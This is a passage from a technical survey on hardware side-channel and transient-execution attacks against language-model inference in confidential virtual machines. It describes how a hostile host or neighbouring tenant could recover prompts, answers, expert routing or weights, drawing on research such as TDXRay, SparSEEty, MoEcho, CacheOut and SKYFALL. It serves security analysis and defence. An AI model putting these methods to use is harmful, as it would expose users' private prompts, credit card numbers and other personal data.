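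So these attacks would fail against a neighbouring tenant even without a TEE. A confidential virtual machine adds protection because each machine encrypts its memory with its own key, so identical pages no longer look identical to the host. *Cohere+Reload*, by Giner, Neela and Gruss, points out that a tenant also can't flush a line it has no right to read. The older SGX enclaves are similar. Neela's (2025) lecture slides from Graz University of Technology list Flush+Reload as impossible against them and Prime+Probe as possible.

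Weiss and colleagues' method has another problem in the cloud because the attacker must share a core with the victim. Cloud companies generally don't let different tenants use the same core at the same time, and a tenant can't override the host's scheduling.

A TEE does not offer this protection if the attacker's program runs inside the victim's own confidential virtual machine, perhaps as a plug-in or a tool installed by an AI agent. The hardware treats everything in the virtual machine as trusted, and its operating system shares files between programs as usual. None of the three teams tested this case, but their assumptions about shared memory could all hold there.

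### Prime+Probe between tenants

Prime+Probe on the last-level cache works without shared memory or a shared core, so it is the main method left to a neighbouring tenant. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) showed in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that an ordinary customer could carry out such an attack on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' code in containers. The servers had Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake processors and did not use a TEE. Amazon had previously dismissed such attacks as impractical in the security documentation for its own cloud.

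The first difficulty was the size of the cache. The most common processor in these data centres has 57,344 last-level cache sets, and a tenant can't tell which of its memory addresses belong to which set. It has to find out by trial and error while other tenants' activity disturbs the measurements. A container may exist for only a few minutes, but the team estimated that the best earlier methods would need at least 14.6 hours to map the whole cache under these conditions. The team's own method took 2.4 minutes.

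Newer server caches also make the attack harder. Since Skylake, the last-level cache in Intel's server chips doesn't necessarily contain the data that a core keeps in its private caches, so filling the last-level cache may not evict the victim's data. However, the cores share a directory that records what their private caches hold. When a set in this directory overflows, the processor drops an entry and removes the corresponding line from the private cache. An attacker can therefore evict the victim's data by filling the directory set that tracks it.

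Zhao and colleagues attacked a flawed digital-signature program whose memory accesses depended on a secret number. Once on the same machine as the victim, they recovered a median of 81% of the number's bits, in about 19 seconds on average. This disproves the claim that cloud noise makes such attacks impractical, but signature code is a much easier target than a language model.

The signature program used the same few cache sets at regular intervals, so Zhao and colleagues could search for that rhythm to find the right sets among the noise. A language model also works at a steady rhythm, but it usually reads a different row of the embedding table for each new token, and the attacker gets only one chance to observe each lookup.

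The attacker would also have far more memory to watch. The embedding table of Llama 3.1 8B fills about 16.4 million cache lines at 16 bits per number. An average of 286 of these lines map to each of the cache's 57,344 sets, so activity in one set would leave the attacker with hundreds of candidate tokens. Each lookup touches 128 lines, so the attacker could in principle narrow down the candidates by combining several sets, but this would require monitoring a large part of the cache within the few milliseconds between tokens.

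The attacker would also have to learn which sets correspond to which rows. This is hard without shared memory, because the operating system scatters the table's pages across physical memory. Gao and colleagues expect that an attacker would first need to study the victim as it runs, and that a language model could then help choose among the candidates.

Weiss and colleagues tried Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, targeting the decode table, but gave up because they couldn't check enough sets in the short time a conversion takes. They used personal computers with last-level caches of 8 and 16 MB, whereas Zhao and colleagues' typical cloud server has a 38.5 MB last-level cache shared with many other customers.

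A neighbouring tenant might more easily find out when a model is generating text and roughly how many tokens it produces. The code that converts tokens back to text runs once per token at a steady pace, much like the signal that Zhao and colleagues looked for. This would still be a leak, but it would reveal far less than the text itself.

### Evidence from confidential virtual machines

Memory encryption doesn't prevent Prime+Probe, because cache lines from a confidential virtual machine take up space like any others. Hornetz and colleagues cite successful Prime+Probe attacks on AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX.

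In the published demonstrations against confidential virtual machines, the attacker controls the host and therefore its scheduling, which removes most of the difficulties an attacking tenant faces. The host also knows which physical memory belongs to the victim, and both Intel's and AMD's designs have turned out to leak information to anyone who can address that memory directly.

On TDX, the host can't read the victim's memory but can still make the processor flush it from the cache. How long a flush takes depends on whether the data was cached, so the host can detect the victim's accesses without sharing memory with it. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) used this method to recover an AES key after observing 8,986 encryptions.

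Giner and colleagues attacked SEV-SNP by exploiting how AMD's chips keep two versions of the same data consistent. The virtual machine works with unencrypted data, while the host can read the same memory in encrypted form, and both versions can end up in the cache. When one side uses its version, the processor removes the other's from the cache. The host can therefore time its reads of the encrypted version and tell from a delay that the virtual machine has recently used that part of memory.

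The signal usually locates a memory access to within half a page, and in favourable cases to within 256 bytes. Giner and colleagues recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single run on AMD EPYC server processors, with 99.7% of the bits correct. They didn't test the method on a language model, but half a page would be precise enough to identify a token whose embedding row fills two pages. An ordinary tenant can't use this method, because a virtual machine can't address memory outside its own allocation.

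There appears to be no published attack in which an ordinary virtual machine has recovered prompts, answers or weights from a confidential one through the CPU cache. This is less reassuring than a hardware guarantee would be. AMD and Intel leave it to software to defend against cache side channels, and Zhao and colleagues found a practical way to do in minutes what had previously taken many hours. Weights are at less risk, because access patterns reveal little about their values.

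The risk to text depends partly on where the lookups happen. An embedding table in CPU memory is the easier target, because every lookup touches dozens of cache lines or more. Entries in the tokenizer and the decode table are much smaller, so a neighbouring tenant would have great difficulty telling them apart, but a hostile host can, as Hornetz and colleagues showed with the tokenizer.

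## Recovering prompts when the host itself is hostile

The host schedules the victim and manages its memory, so it can choose when to observe a lookup, whereas a neighbouring tenant gets one brief chance and can't choose the moment. The host can stop a confidential virtual machine at a particular memory access, inspect the cache, and let the machine carry on. Two attacks from 2026, TDXRay and SparSEEty, recovered prompts this way from virtual machines running under Intel TDX. Both require control of the hypervisor, so an ordinary tenant can't carry out either.

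### What control of the host adds

The basic technique is page-fault tracing. Before using a page of a virtual machine's memory, the processor must look up its physical location. If the page is unavailable, the processor raises a fault, stops the virtual machine and passes control to the host. Faults have legitimate uses, such as fetching a page from disk when a program first needs it, but a hostile host can make pages unavailable on purpose. At each fault, the host records which page the virtual machine tried to use, makes the page available again and resumes the virtual machine. This gives the host an ordered list of the pages used. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host never needs to read the pages' contents.

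A host that watches a program's page faults avoids most of the noise that affects cache attacks, because a fault either happens or it doesn't. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) credits the technique to Xu and colleagues, who used it on SGX enclaves to reconstruct which branches a program took and which data it accessed. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the SNPeek toolkit can force a fault whenever the virtual machine requests a page. Each fault shows whether the page holds code or data, according to *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026). The attacker needs root access (full administrative control) on the host.

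The host can get finer detail by pausing the victim more often. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that a host can reliably stop an SEV-SNP virtual machine after every instruction, and applied this in a cache attack on Linux's disk encryption. The time an instruction takes also gives clues about its type.

Single-stepping is much harder on TDX, where Intel's protection lets the victim run a random number of instructions before the host regains control. Researchers defeated the first version by slowing the processor's clock, and Intel responded by counting instructions instead of measuring time. Rauscher and colleagues then found a way to predict the random numbers, but each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, long enough for a simple time limit to detect the attack. In TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues therefore used page faults instead of single-stepping, since a fault stops the victim while the cache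 still holds the lines it has just used.

### Four ways to observe a TDX virtual machine

Under TDX, Intel's module controls the page tables, so the host can't edit them directly. But the host sometimes has to make pages temporarily unavailable for legitimate reasons, such as moving a virtual machine to another server, and the module provides commands for this. The first of the four methods, SEPTrace, uses these commands to block a set of pages. When the victim touches one, the module passes the fault and the page's address to the host. The host unblocks only that page, then blocks it again once the victim moves on to another. To search a large area quickly, the host can merge small pages into 2 MiB ones and later split the interesting ones back into 4 KiB pages.

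Load+Probe reveals which 64-byte lines the victim used. The host can't read the victim's memory, but the time an attempted read takes depends on how the victim has used that line. The processor can't cache the same line under two encryption keys at once, so it must first remove the victim's copy. Reading a line that the victim hadn't used took about 350 clock cycles. On one chip, the read took over 150 cycles longer if the victim had read the line, and longer still if the victim had written to it. Load+Probe targets one exact line, whereas Prime+Probe can't distinguish between addresses that share a cache set. Load+Probe also works from any core.

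TSX-Probe uses transactions instead of a timer. Transactions are an Intel feature that groups memory operations so that either all take effect or none do. A transaction aborts if it tries to read a line that the victim has left in the core's innermost cache. The host's code has to run on the same core as the victim, which is easy if the host has just interrupted the victim there.

MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something accesses a chosen memory location. The host chooses a location in the victim's memory, so the core wakes when the victim accesses it. This causes no page faults, which makes the attack harder to detect, but unrelated interrupts can also wake the core.

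The researchers ran their experiments on three generations of Intel server processors (Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P) with TDX enabled. To compare the cache methods, they attacked the lookup-table version of AES and tried to recover part of the first byte of its key. TSX-Probe succeeded in all 1,000 runs with 100 encryptions per input value, which took 89 milliseconds. Load+Probe with a timer needed 2,000 encryptions per value to reach a 99.4% success rate, and MWAIT-Probe reached 97.7% with 5,000.

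TDXRay, the complete tool, combines page faults with either Load+Probe or TSX-Probe. When a fault shows that the victim has moved on from a page, the host checks which of that page's 64 cache lines the victim used. If the victim takes too long to reach another monitored page, those lines may already have left the cache. The host therefore also blocks a "synchronization page", which the victim always touches soon after the lookup, so that the check happens in time.

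### How a tokenizer reveals "Hello World"

The tokenizer in llama.cpp, the serving engine that Hornetz and colleagues attacked, keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. To look up a piece of text, it applies a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the text into a bucket number. Each bucket is a list of entries that pair a piece of text with its token number. The tokenizer checks the bucket's entries one by one and stops when it finds the text.

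The vocabulary and the hash function are public, so the attacker knows which entries are in each bucket and in what order. The entries of one bucket usually lie on different pages, which means that each step through the list causes a new page fault. The program touches the synchronization page after every lookup, which separates one lookup from the next. For "Hello World", the host sees this sequence:

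| Page the victim touches | Entries on the cache lines used | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| First vocabulary page | "PAINT" | The lookup is in bucket 2,813 |
| Second vocabulary page | "Hello" or "fection" | Only "Hello" is in bucket 2,813 |
| Synchronization page | None | The search stopped, so the text was "Hello" |
| Third vocabulary page | " Gener" or "ledge" | Two buckets are possible |
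| Fourth vocabulary page | "thereum" | The lookup is in bucket 3,642 |
| Fifth vocabulary page | " World" or "PE" | Only " World" is in bucket 3,642 |
| Synchronization page | None | The search stopped, so the text was " World" |

Even cache-line precision can leave two candidates, because neighbouring entries may share a line. The earlier steps of the search usually identify the right one by revealing the bucket. If the program finds its text at the first entry, there are no earlier steps, so the attacker guesses the candidate that comes first on the page and is right in most cases.

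Real prompts produce messier traces because the tokenizer builds long pieces of text out of short ones and looks up many fragments along the way. For a prompt that begins with "Please", it also looks up "Pl", "lea" and "lease". When a fragment isn't in the vocabulary, the program searches to the end of a bucket without finding a match, and the attacker mistakes the last entry for part of the prompt.

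The prompt is still easy to find in this clutter. After the tokenizer determines the final pieces, it looks them up in order, so each line of the prompt appears as one continuous, readable run. Hornetz and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT5-nano, to pick out these runs.

Running the model on a GPU gives no protection, because the leak occurs on the CPU before the model starts computing. The attacker also doesn't need the weights. Companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so users' prompts could leak even if the company's own weights stay secret. A completely private vocabulary would defeat the attack as published, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such vocabularies rare.

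### Finding the vocabulary in memory

The attacker must first find the vocabulary in memory. Each entry has a fixed position within its page, but the operating system scatters the pages across memory. For Llama 3.2, the attacker must locate 2,175 pages. Finding one entry on a page is enough to locate all the others on it.

The attacker does this by sending prompts to the model while tracing its memory:

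1. Choose a token from the page to be found, and send a prompt that repeats it about ten times.
2. Send a second prompt with twice as many repetitions.
3. Send a third prompt that repeats a different token.
4. Look for a page that the victim uses about twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third.

Typically three candidate pages remain, and the order in which the victim uses them identifies the right one. The third prompt can also test another page, so the setup takes about 4,000 prompts. The setup took roughly six hours and located the pages with nearly perfect accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues propose testing 50 tokens in each prompt, which would cut the total to about 120 prompts.

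A hostile host must therefore also be able to use the service. For a public chatbot, that takes only an account. Access is harder to get if the virtual machine accepts requests from just one customer. The vocabulary stays in place until the program restarts, so the attacker can set up once and then spy on any number of prompts.

### How much text TDXRay recovered

The main test used the one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Both models ran entirely on the CPU, in a TDX virtual machine with one virtual processor and 8 GB of memory on a Xeon 6736P. The researchers took 500 one-sentence questions from a standard reading-comprehension dataset and let the victim process each one only once. They assumed that the attacker had already located the vocabulary.

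The similarity score is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the recovered text into the original, divided by the length of the longer text and subtracted from one.

| Result for 500 questions | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Perfect recoveries | 287 | 316 |
| Similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |

GPT5-nano cleaned up the output in this test, and it may have repaired damaged questions by guessing the missing words. A second test rules out guessing for at least some of the leak. The researchers generated 500 fictitious customer profiles and searched the raw output for exact copies of the private details. They found complete credit card details (number, expiry date and security code) in 79.2% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 93.6% for Gemma 3, and US Social Security numbers in 90.8% and 99.8% respectively. Nobody can guess such numbers from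 context, so this is stronger evidence than the similarity scores.

A user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question with monitoring on took an average of only 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3.

Hornetz and colleagues expect that a host could also recover the model's answers by watching accesses to the table that turns token numbers back into text, but they didn't test this. A host that can see individual cache lines would have far fewer candidate tokens than Weiss and colleagues had when they attacked the same step with Prime+Probe.

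In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues reported the attack to Intel and to companies whose private AI services depend on TEEs, such as Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI. A data-oblivious tokenizer would close this leak but not those in the model's computation, which the second attack exploits.

### Reading tokens from the neurons a model skips

A standard model reads all its weights for every token, but some serving engines save time by skipping weights that won't affect the result. Which weights they skip depends on the token.

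The savings come from the feed-forward network, a part of each layer that expands a token's vector into thousands of values, called neurons, and then shrinks it again. Between these two steps, many models apply a function called ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. A neuron whose value is zero is inactive and contributes nothing to the shrinking step, so the engine doesn't need to read that neuron's weights. In the ReLU-type models that Jo, Park and colleagues examined in *SparSEEty* (2026), the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 26% of tokens.

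For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the weights for one neuron in the shrinking step take up 8 KiB, or two pages. The host can therefore tell from page faults whether a neuron was active, without probing the cache.

The attacker in SparSEEty controls the host but can't send prompts to the model, so they have to find the weights in memory another way. The host provides the virtual machine's disk, so the attacker can see when the virtual machine loads each part of the model file. The data arrive in a buffer shared with the host, and the virtual machine then copies them into its private memory. The attacker blocks access to recently allocated pages at that moment, and the next page fault shows where the data were copied.

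Tracing every neuron would cause so many faults that the victim might notice the slowdown. In most tests, Jo and colleagues traced at most 100 neurons, all in the first layer, where activity still depends closely on the current token. They chose the neurons whose combined on-off patterns best distinguish tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. In theory, 15 neurons could be enough for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, since 15 on-off values allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns. The patterns of real neurons aren't that evenly distributed, so the attacker needs more.

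The attacker also has to know where one token's pattern ends and the next begins, even though the engine divides the work among several processor cores. Jo and colleagues blocked pages of code that every core has to execute between tokens. The faults mark the boundaries and hold each core until the others catch up. The method also works for prompts, because the engine they attacked shrinks the prompt's vectors one token at a time.

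Turning the patterns into text happens later, on the attacker's own computer. The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights and works through the text from the beginning:

1. Run the model on the tokens recovered so far, and rank the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next.
2. Starting with the likeliest token, compute which of the monitored neurons it would activate.
3. Accept the first token whose pattern matches the observed one, then move on to the next position.

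The ranking speeds up the search and helps choose between tokens that produce the same pattern. It also affects which mistakes occur. With only 40 neurons monitored, "19 April 1984" was recovered as "19 April 2001" in one prompt, and an eavesdropper couldn't tell from the sentence that the year was wrong.

### How well SparSEEty worked

Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, an engine based on llama.cpp, in a TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors. The server had two Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+ processors, and the models ran without a GPU. They tested the attack on OPT-6.7b, ReluLLaMA-7B, Nemotron-3-8B, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b.

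The researchers scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures how many short token sequences two texts share, with 1 as a perfect score. With 100 monitored neurons, the attack scored above 0.95 for every model on all five collections of prompts, which included airline reviews, medical questions and legal texts. It recovered both prompts and answers. For most models, the attack needed only about 30 neurons to come close to this accuracy, but for OPT-6.7b it needed at least 80 because so few of that model's neurons are active at a time.

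Monitoring a small set of neurons slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%, which would be much easier to notice.

The attack requires model weights, but public ones can be enough. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and keep only the adapter secret. Jo and colleagues repeated the attack on five adapted models using just the public base weights. It scored at least 0.98 on four of them with 200 monitored neurons, and 0.91 on OPT-6.7b with 400. The attack as tested doesn't work if the whole model is private. The researchers suggest that an attacker who can send prompts might record the patterns those prompts produce and use them in place of the weights.

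| | TDXRay | SparSEEty |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leak | Vocabulary lookups in the tokenizer | Weights that the engine reads or skips |
| Precision needed | Cache line | Page |
| Text recovered in tests | Prompts | Prompts and answers |
| Attacker has to send prompts | Yes | No |
| Attacker has to know | Vocabulary | Vocabulary and base weights |
| Virtual processors in the test | 1 | 16 |
| Effect of running the model on a GPU | None expected | Protects the text if the CPU does none of the skipping |

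SparSEEty depends on an optimisation that many services don't use. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b don't have ReLU, so Jo and colleagues modified the engine to discard the weaker half of each layer's values. Turning the optimisation off stops the leak but loses a speedup of up to twofold.

### Does mixture-of-experts routing leak too?

Mixture-of-experts models skip weights by design. In each layer, a small component called the router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token, based on the token and its context. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses six per token.

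The complete record of these choices reveals nearly all of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits of information. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Much of the information is repeated across layers, but the 24 choices together still provide plenty.

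Nuriyev and Kulp trained a network to guess each token from the experts the model chose for it, and it was right 63.1% of the time. A second network that used the choices for 32 consecutive tokens together was right 91.2% of the time. They recorded the choices directly from the model, without a TEE, so these figures apply to an attacker who already has a perfect record and don't show how to obtain one.

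In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) did obtain such records through side channels, again without a TEE. They ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on a machine with an AMD Ryzen Threadripper Pro processor and an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The attacker was another program on the same machine that shared the model's software library with the victim. The CPU attacks also required sharing a core with the victim, and the GPU attacks required access to the GPU's performance counters, which were available without root privileges on their system.

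The attacker can see more during decode than during prefill. During prefill, the engine groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert handled. During decode, the model processes one token at a time, and the attacker can learn which experts each token used.

To follow decoding on the CPU, the attacker had the operating system move one page of each expert out of memory. After the model produced a token, the attacker timed reads of those pages. A fast read meant that the model had just brought that expert's page back into memory. This method identified 99.2% of the experts correctly and recovered 92.8% of the answer's tokens. On the GPU, a similar method used the cache of recent address translations and recovered 82.5% of the tokens.

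The token counts from prefill are less informative but can still expose private facts. Ding and colleagues used them to infer details from health records in a fixed format with 99.8% accuracy. For short, unstructured prompts, they picked the right illness out of 116 only 56.5% of the time, even with counts recorded directly from the model. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a simple classifier used token counts to identify which of 16 groups of organisms a genome came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% by chance.

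These attacks depend on training data that resembles the victim's text. When Ding and colleagues trained their decoder on one subject and attacked answers about another, accuracy fell to between 68% and 86%. Other programs using the same model also make the memory measurements less reliable.

Weaker evidence comes from *GATEBLEED* (2025), which exploits power-saving in AMX, a matrix-arithmetic unit inside Intel's processor cores. The attack identified with 100% accuracy which of two experts a small test model had used, but only when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. The 64 experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite don't meet that condition because they are all the same size.

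No published work seems to have measured a hostile host recovering which experts a model uses inside a confidential virtual machine. If the experts are in CPU memory, though, page-fault tracing should work. One of DeepSeek-V2 Lite's experts has 8.65 million weights, which fill more than 4,000 pages at two bytes per weight. SparSEEty picked out neurons that fill only two pages each, so experts should be much easier targets. During decode, the host could tell whether the model used an expert by blocking just one of that expert's pages. Prefill would reveal less, because a long prompt is likely to use most of the experts.

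Some routing leaks can be exploited without observing the hardware. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) considered models in which experts choose tokens, instead of tokens choosing experts. An attacker whose requests share a batch with the victim's can affect the victim's routing and learn from the results. They extracted a whole prompt from a two-layer version of Mixtral, using about 100 requests per token. A TEE wouldn't prevent this, since it doesn't separate users of the same service from each other.

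### Busy servers, larger models and GPUs

Both attacks on TDX used models with at most about eight billion weights. Model size matters little for TDXRay, because the work of tokenizing depends on the vocabulary and the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has about the same vocabulary size as the one-billion-weight model in the test. SparSEEty monitors only the first layer, so a larger model would not necessarily be safer from it either. But larger models are more likely to run on GPUs, where the host can't block individual pages of weights in the same way.

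Dividing the model between CPU and GPU gives mixed protection. Jo and colleagues considered a server that keeps the most frequently active half of the neurons on the GPU, so the attacker can watch only the other half. For three of the five models, 50 of the remaining neurons were enough for a perfect score. With 400 neurons, the score dropped to 0.90 for Nemotron-3-8B and to 0.03 for OPT-6.7b. Protection therefore depends on which neurons carry the information, and an operator would have to measure this for each model.

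Moving a mixture-of-experts model to the GPU changes which attackers matter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a confidential GPU has to turn off measurement features like the performance counters that Ding and colleagues used in one of their GPU methods. Ding and colleagues' other GPU method requires the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim.

A busy service would probably hinder the attacker more than a large model would. TDXRay's victim had one virtual processor and handled one prompt at a time. If several processors tokenized different users' prompts at once, their lookups would mix, and a page that the host had unblocked for one processor would be open to the others too. SparSEEty worked with 16 virtual processors, but all of them were working on the same request. Jo and colleagues assumed that each customer rents a separate virtual machine, and an engine that combined several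 users' tokens in one step would blur the patterns. A hostile host can limit this overlap between users, since it controls network traffic and can delay other users' requests until the victim's prompt has been processed.

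## Reading data left in processor buffers

Access patterns reveal almost nothing about the values of a model's weights, but transient execution can expose those values. Processors run some instructions ahead of time and later discard them, and an attacker can make the discarded instructions use someone else's data. Researchers have read encryption keys this way and, in one case, the weights of a very small neural network.

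### How discarded instructions leak data

When a program reads from memory, the processor has to translate the address and check that the program may use it. This takes time, so the processor starts on the next instructions before it knows the outcome. If the read is invalid, the processor discards all results that depended on it. But the discarded instructions may already have brought data into the cache, and the processor does not undo that.

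Data also pass through small buffers inside each core, which can still hold values from whichever program used them last. An attacker exploits these leftovers in four steps:

1. The attacker's program attempts a read that is bound to fail.
2. Before the failure takes effect, the processor briefly supplies a stale value from a buffer.
3. Transient instructions use that value to pick one of 256 cache lines in the attacker's own memory, one for each value a byte can have.
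4. The processor discards the work, but the line stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each line, and the fast one reveals the byte.

The last two steps are Flush+Reload on the attacker's own memory, so the attacker and victim don't need to share memory. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because it doesn't cover data inside the chip, and data-oblivious code doesn't prevent it because it hides only access patterns.

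Spectre attacks instead mislead the processor's predictions so that the victim transiently runs a piece of its own code on a secret. The victim is allowed to read the secret, so no access check fails, but the attacker has to find a suitable piece of code, called a gadget, in the victim's software.

| Place in the core | What it holds | Attacks that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Line fill buffers | Data on the way into the innermost cache | RIDL, ZombieLoad, CacheOut |
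| Load ports | Data that the core has just read | RIDL |
| Store buffer (AMD: store queue) | Data waiting for the core to write it | Fallout, TSA-SQ |
| Innermost data cache | Recently used data | Foreshadow, TSA-L1, SKYFALL |

Meltdown and Spectre became public in 2018 and broke the separation between programs and between a program and the operating system. Foreshadow, also called L1TF, followed the same year and could read whatever was in the innermost cache, including data from SGX enclaves. RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad, published in 2019, read data from processor buffers. Intel groups them under the name Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS). These attacks gave the attacker little control over which data they read, and *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) removed this limit, one of their main ones. In July 2025, AMD disclosed a related family of attacks on its own processors,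 Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). *Information disclosure in AMD CPUs* (Cybersecurity Help, April 2026) described another AMD flaw, of low severity, that lets a local user sample data from the circuit that divides floating-point numbers.

### CacheOut and a network of 376 weights

Intel's first remedy for MDS was to overwrite the buffers whenever a core switched from one program or virtual machine to another. Van Schaik and colleagues found a way to put data back into the buffers after they were overwritten. When the innermost cache evicts data that a program has modified, the data often pass through a line fill buffer. An attacker can wait until the system has cleared the buffers, then fill part of the cache to push the victim's data into one of them. The attacker controls which data leak by choosing which part of the cache to fill.

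The attacker needs no special privileges but must run on the same core as the victim and use TSX, the Intel transaction feature that TDXRay uses for one of its probes. The attack worked even on a Whiskey Lake laptop chip that Intel had designed to resist MDS.

One of the victims was a small neural network that identified which of three languages a text was in. It had 376 weights of 32 bits each, 1,504 bytes in all. In a test without a TEE, the attacker ran on the core's other hardware thread while the network classified one text after another. After 40 seconds, the attacker's best guess was right for 95.2% of the weights. Van Schaik and colleagues repeated the test between two ordinary virtual machines on the laptop chip (an i7-8665U), again without a TEE, and the attacker's best guess was right for 93.95% of the weights after 377 seconds.

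The attacker had to know where each value belonged, because they couldn't tell from unlabelled numbers which weight connects which neurons. The researchers had examined the program beforehand and found that the weights always started at the same position within a page. They also had to clean up the measurements. Taking the most frequent value gave 63% accuracy, and the rest of the improvement came from knowing how the program stores its numbers and that weights tend to be small.

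This attack stole weights across a virtual machine boundary, but it is hard to scale up. The small network fitted easily into the 32 KiB innermost cache, and the victim kept using it. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would fill that cache more than four million times. If the CPU handles those weights at all, they pass through the cache once per token and leave almost immediately.

In a separate test on the same kind of chip, van Schaik and colleagues attacked SGX enclaves. The attacker controlled the operating system, which moves an enclave's pages in and out of protected memory. Moving a page loads its decrypted contents into the cache, so the attacker could read an enclave's data while the enclave wasn't running. The team recovered an image from one enclave, even though Intel had already updated the machine's microcode, the processor's built-in low-level code, to protect SGX against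 an earlier attack of this type.

### Flaws that an ordinary tenant could use

AMD's flaws come partly from a shortcut in the innermost cache. The cache can keep the data for an address in any of several slots. To avoid checking them all, the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address, which AMD calls a microtag. If two addresses have the same microtag, the processor may supply data from the wrong slot before it detects that the full addresses differ. AMD acknowledges in its *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) that this version of the flaw, TSA-L1, may leak data from one virtual machine to another. The risk arises when tenants take turns on a core, not between two hardware threads, because the threads don't share the table of microtags.

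*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak!* (2025), by Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues at Microsoft and ETH Zurich, describes the automated testing tool that led AMD to investigate these flaws. The tool runs test programs on both sides of a boundary, such as the one between two virtual machines, and checks for effects that should not cross it. It found four new leaks, one of them between virtual machines, and raised only two false alarms in 88 machine-days of testing. It also rediscovered every known leak the team expected it to find.

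AMD at first said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to TSA. In November 2026 it corrected this, and a third variant appeared that may expose data in the innermost cache. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), AMD says the attacks require only low privileges but are complex. Neither AMD nor Google reported any real attacks using the flaws. Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between virtual machines and the host, on its Zen 5 servers, but customers still had to protect programs inside each virtual machine from one another.

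Older flaws can also remain exploitable in a working cloud. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, combined L1TF with "half-Spectre", which makes the hypervisor load chosen data into the cache but does not reveal them, so that L1TF could read them there. Acting as an ordinary tenant on Google's cloud, the team extracted the private encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine. The same attack on Amazon's cloud obtained only non-sensitive data from the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' data out of its own reach.

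The VUSec attack does not directly apply to current confidential virtual machines because it needs a processor vulnerable to L1TF. Intel had fixed that flaw in new server chips by 2019, before it introduced TDX. But the attack weakens the assumption that a cloud company's patches have closed every such leak between tenants. The TSA flaws are more relevant to TEEs because they affect processors that run SEV-SNP.

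### SKYFALL on AMD SEV-SNP

*SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, extends TSA to a confidential virtual machine's data. Earlier TSA attacks used microtags of virtual addresses, which programs normally use. The team found that AMD's processors also compute microtags for physical addresses and for memory internal to the processor, so an attacker can choose a virtual address whose microtag matches that of data the attacker has no permission to read.

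The attacker controls the hypervisor and deliberately makes a protected virtual machine fail to start. Before the start fails, the processor loads part of the machine's saved state, including its register contents, into the cache. The processor then returns control to the hypervisor without the usual clean-up, and the hypervisor reads the data left behind.

The researchers tested this on AMD EPYC server processors with SEV-SNP enabled, and recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To make the key easier to capture, they had changed the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. In a real attack, they say, the hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step to step through the virtual machine's execution until the key reaches the registers. SKYFALL can also read the virtual machine's memory to a limited extent, but it mainly endangers secrets small enough to fit in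 registers.

The Hacker News reports that AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November. Customers who run their own servers have to get the update from the server maker, while cloud customers depend on their provider to install it.

### TELESCOPE on Intel TDX

Processor performance counters count events such as executed instructions and wrong predictions. Intel hides a TDX virtual machine's counts from the host by switching the counters off while the virtual machine runs. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) reports a gap in this protection on Emerald Rapids, a recent generation of Intel server processors. Eight of the counters track events for the whole core instead of one hardware thread, so a hostile host can run its own code on the core's other thread and use these counters to observe the victim's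 activity.

One of the eight records how many micro-operations, the small steps that make up each instruction, the processor performs. That number was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from a widely used cryptographic library, with less than one wrong bit on average. This is an ordinary side channel, in which the amount of work depends on the key.

The counter also includes micro-operations that the processor later discards, which lets the attack read memory contents. A Spectre attack normally needs a gadget in the victim's code that leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the secret. Many pieces of code only compare a secret with another value, which leaves no useful trace in the cache. But the two outcomes of a comparison can involve different numbers of micro-operations, so a host that reads the counter can tell them apart. This makes many more gadgets usable. Rauscher and colleagues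 leaked memory from a TDX virtual machine at 52.6 bits per second.

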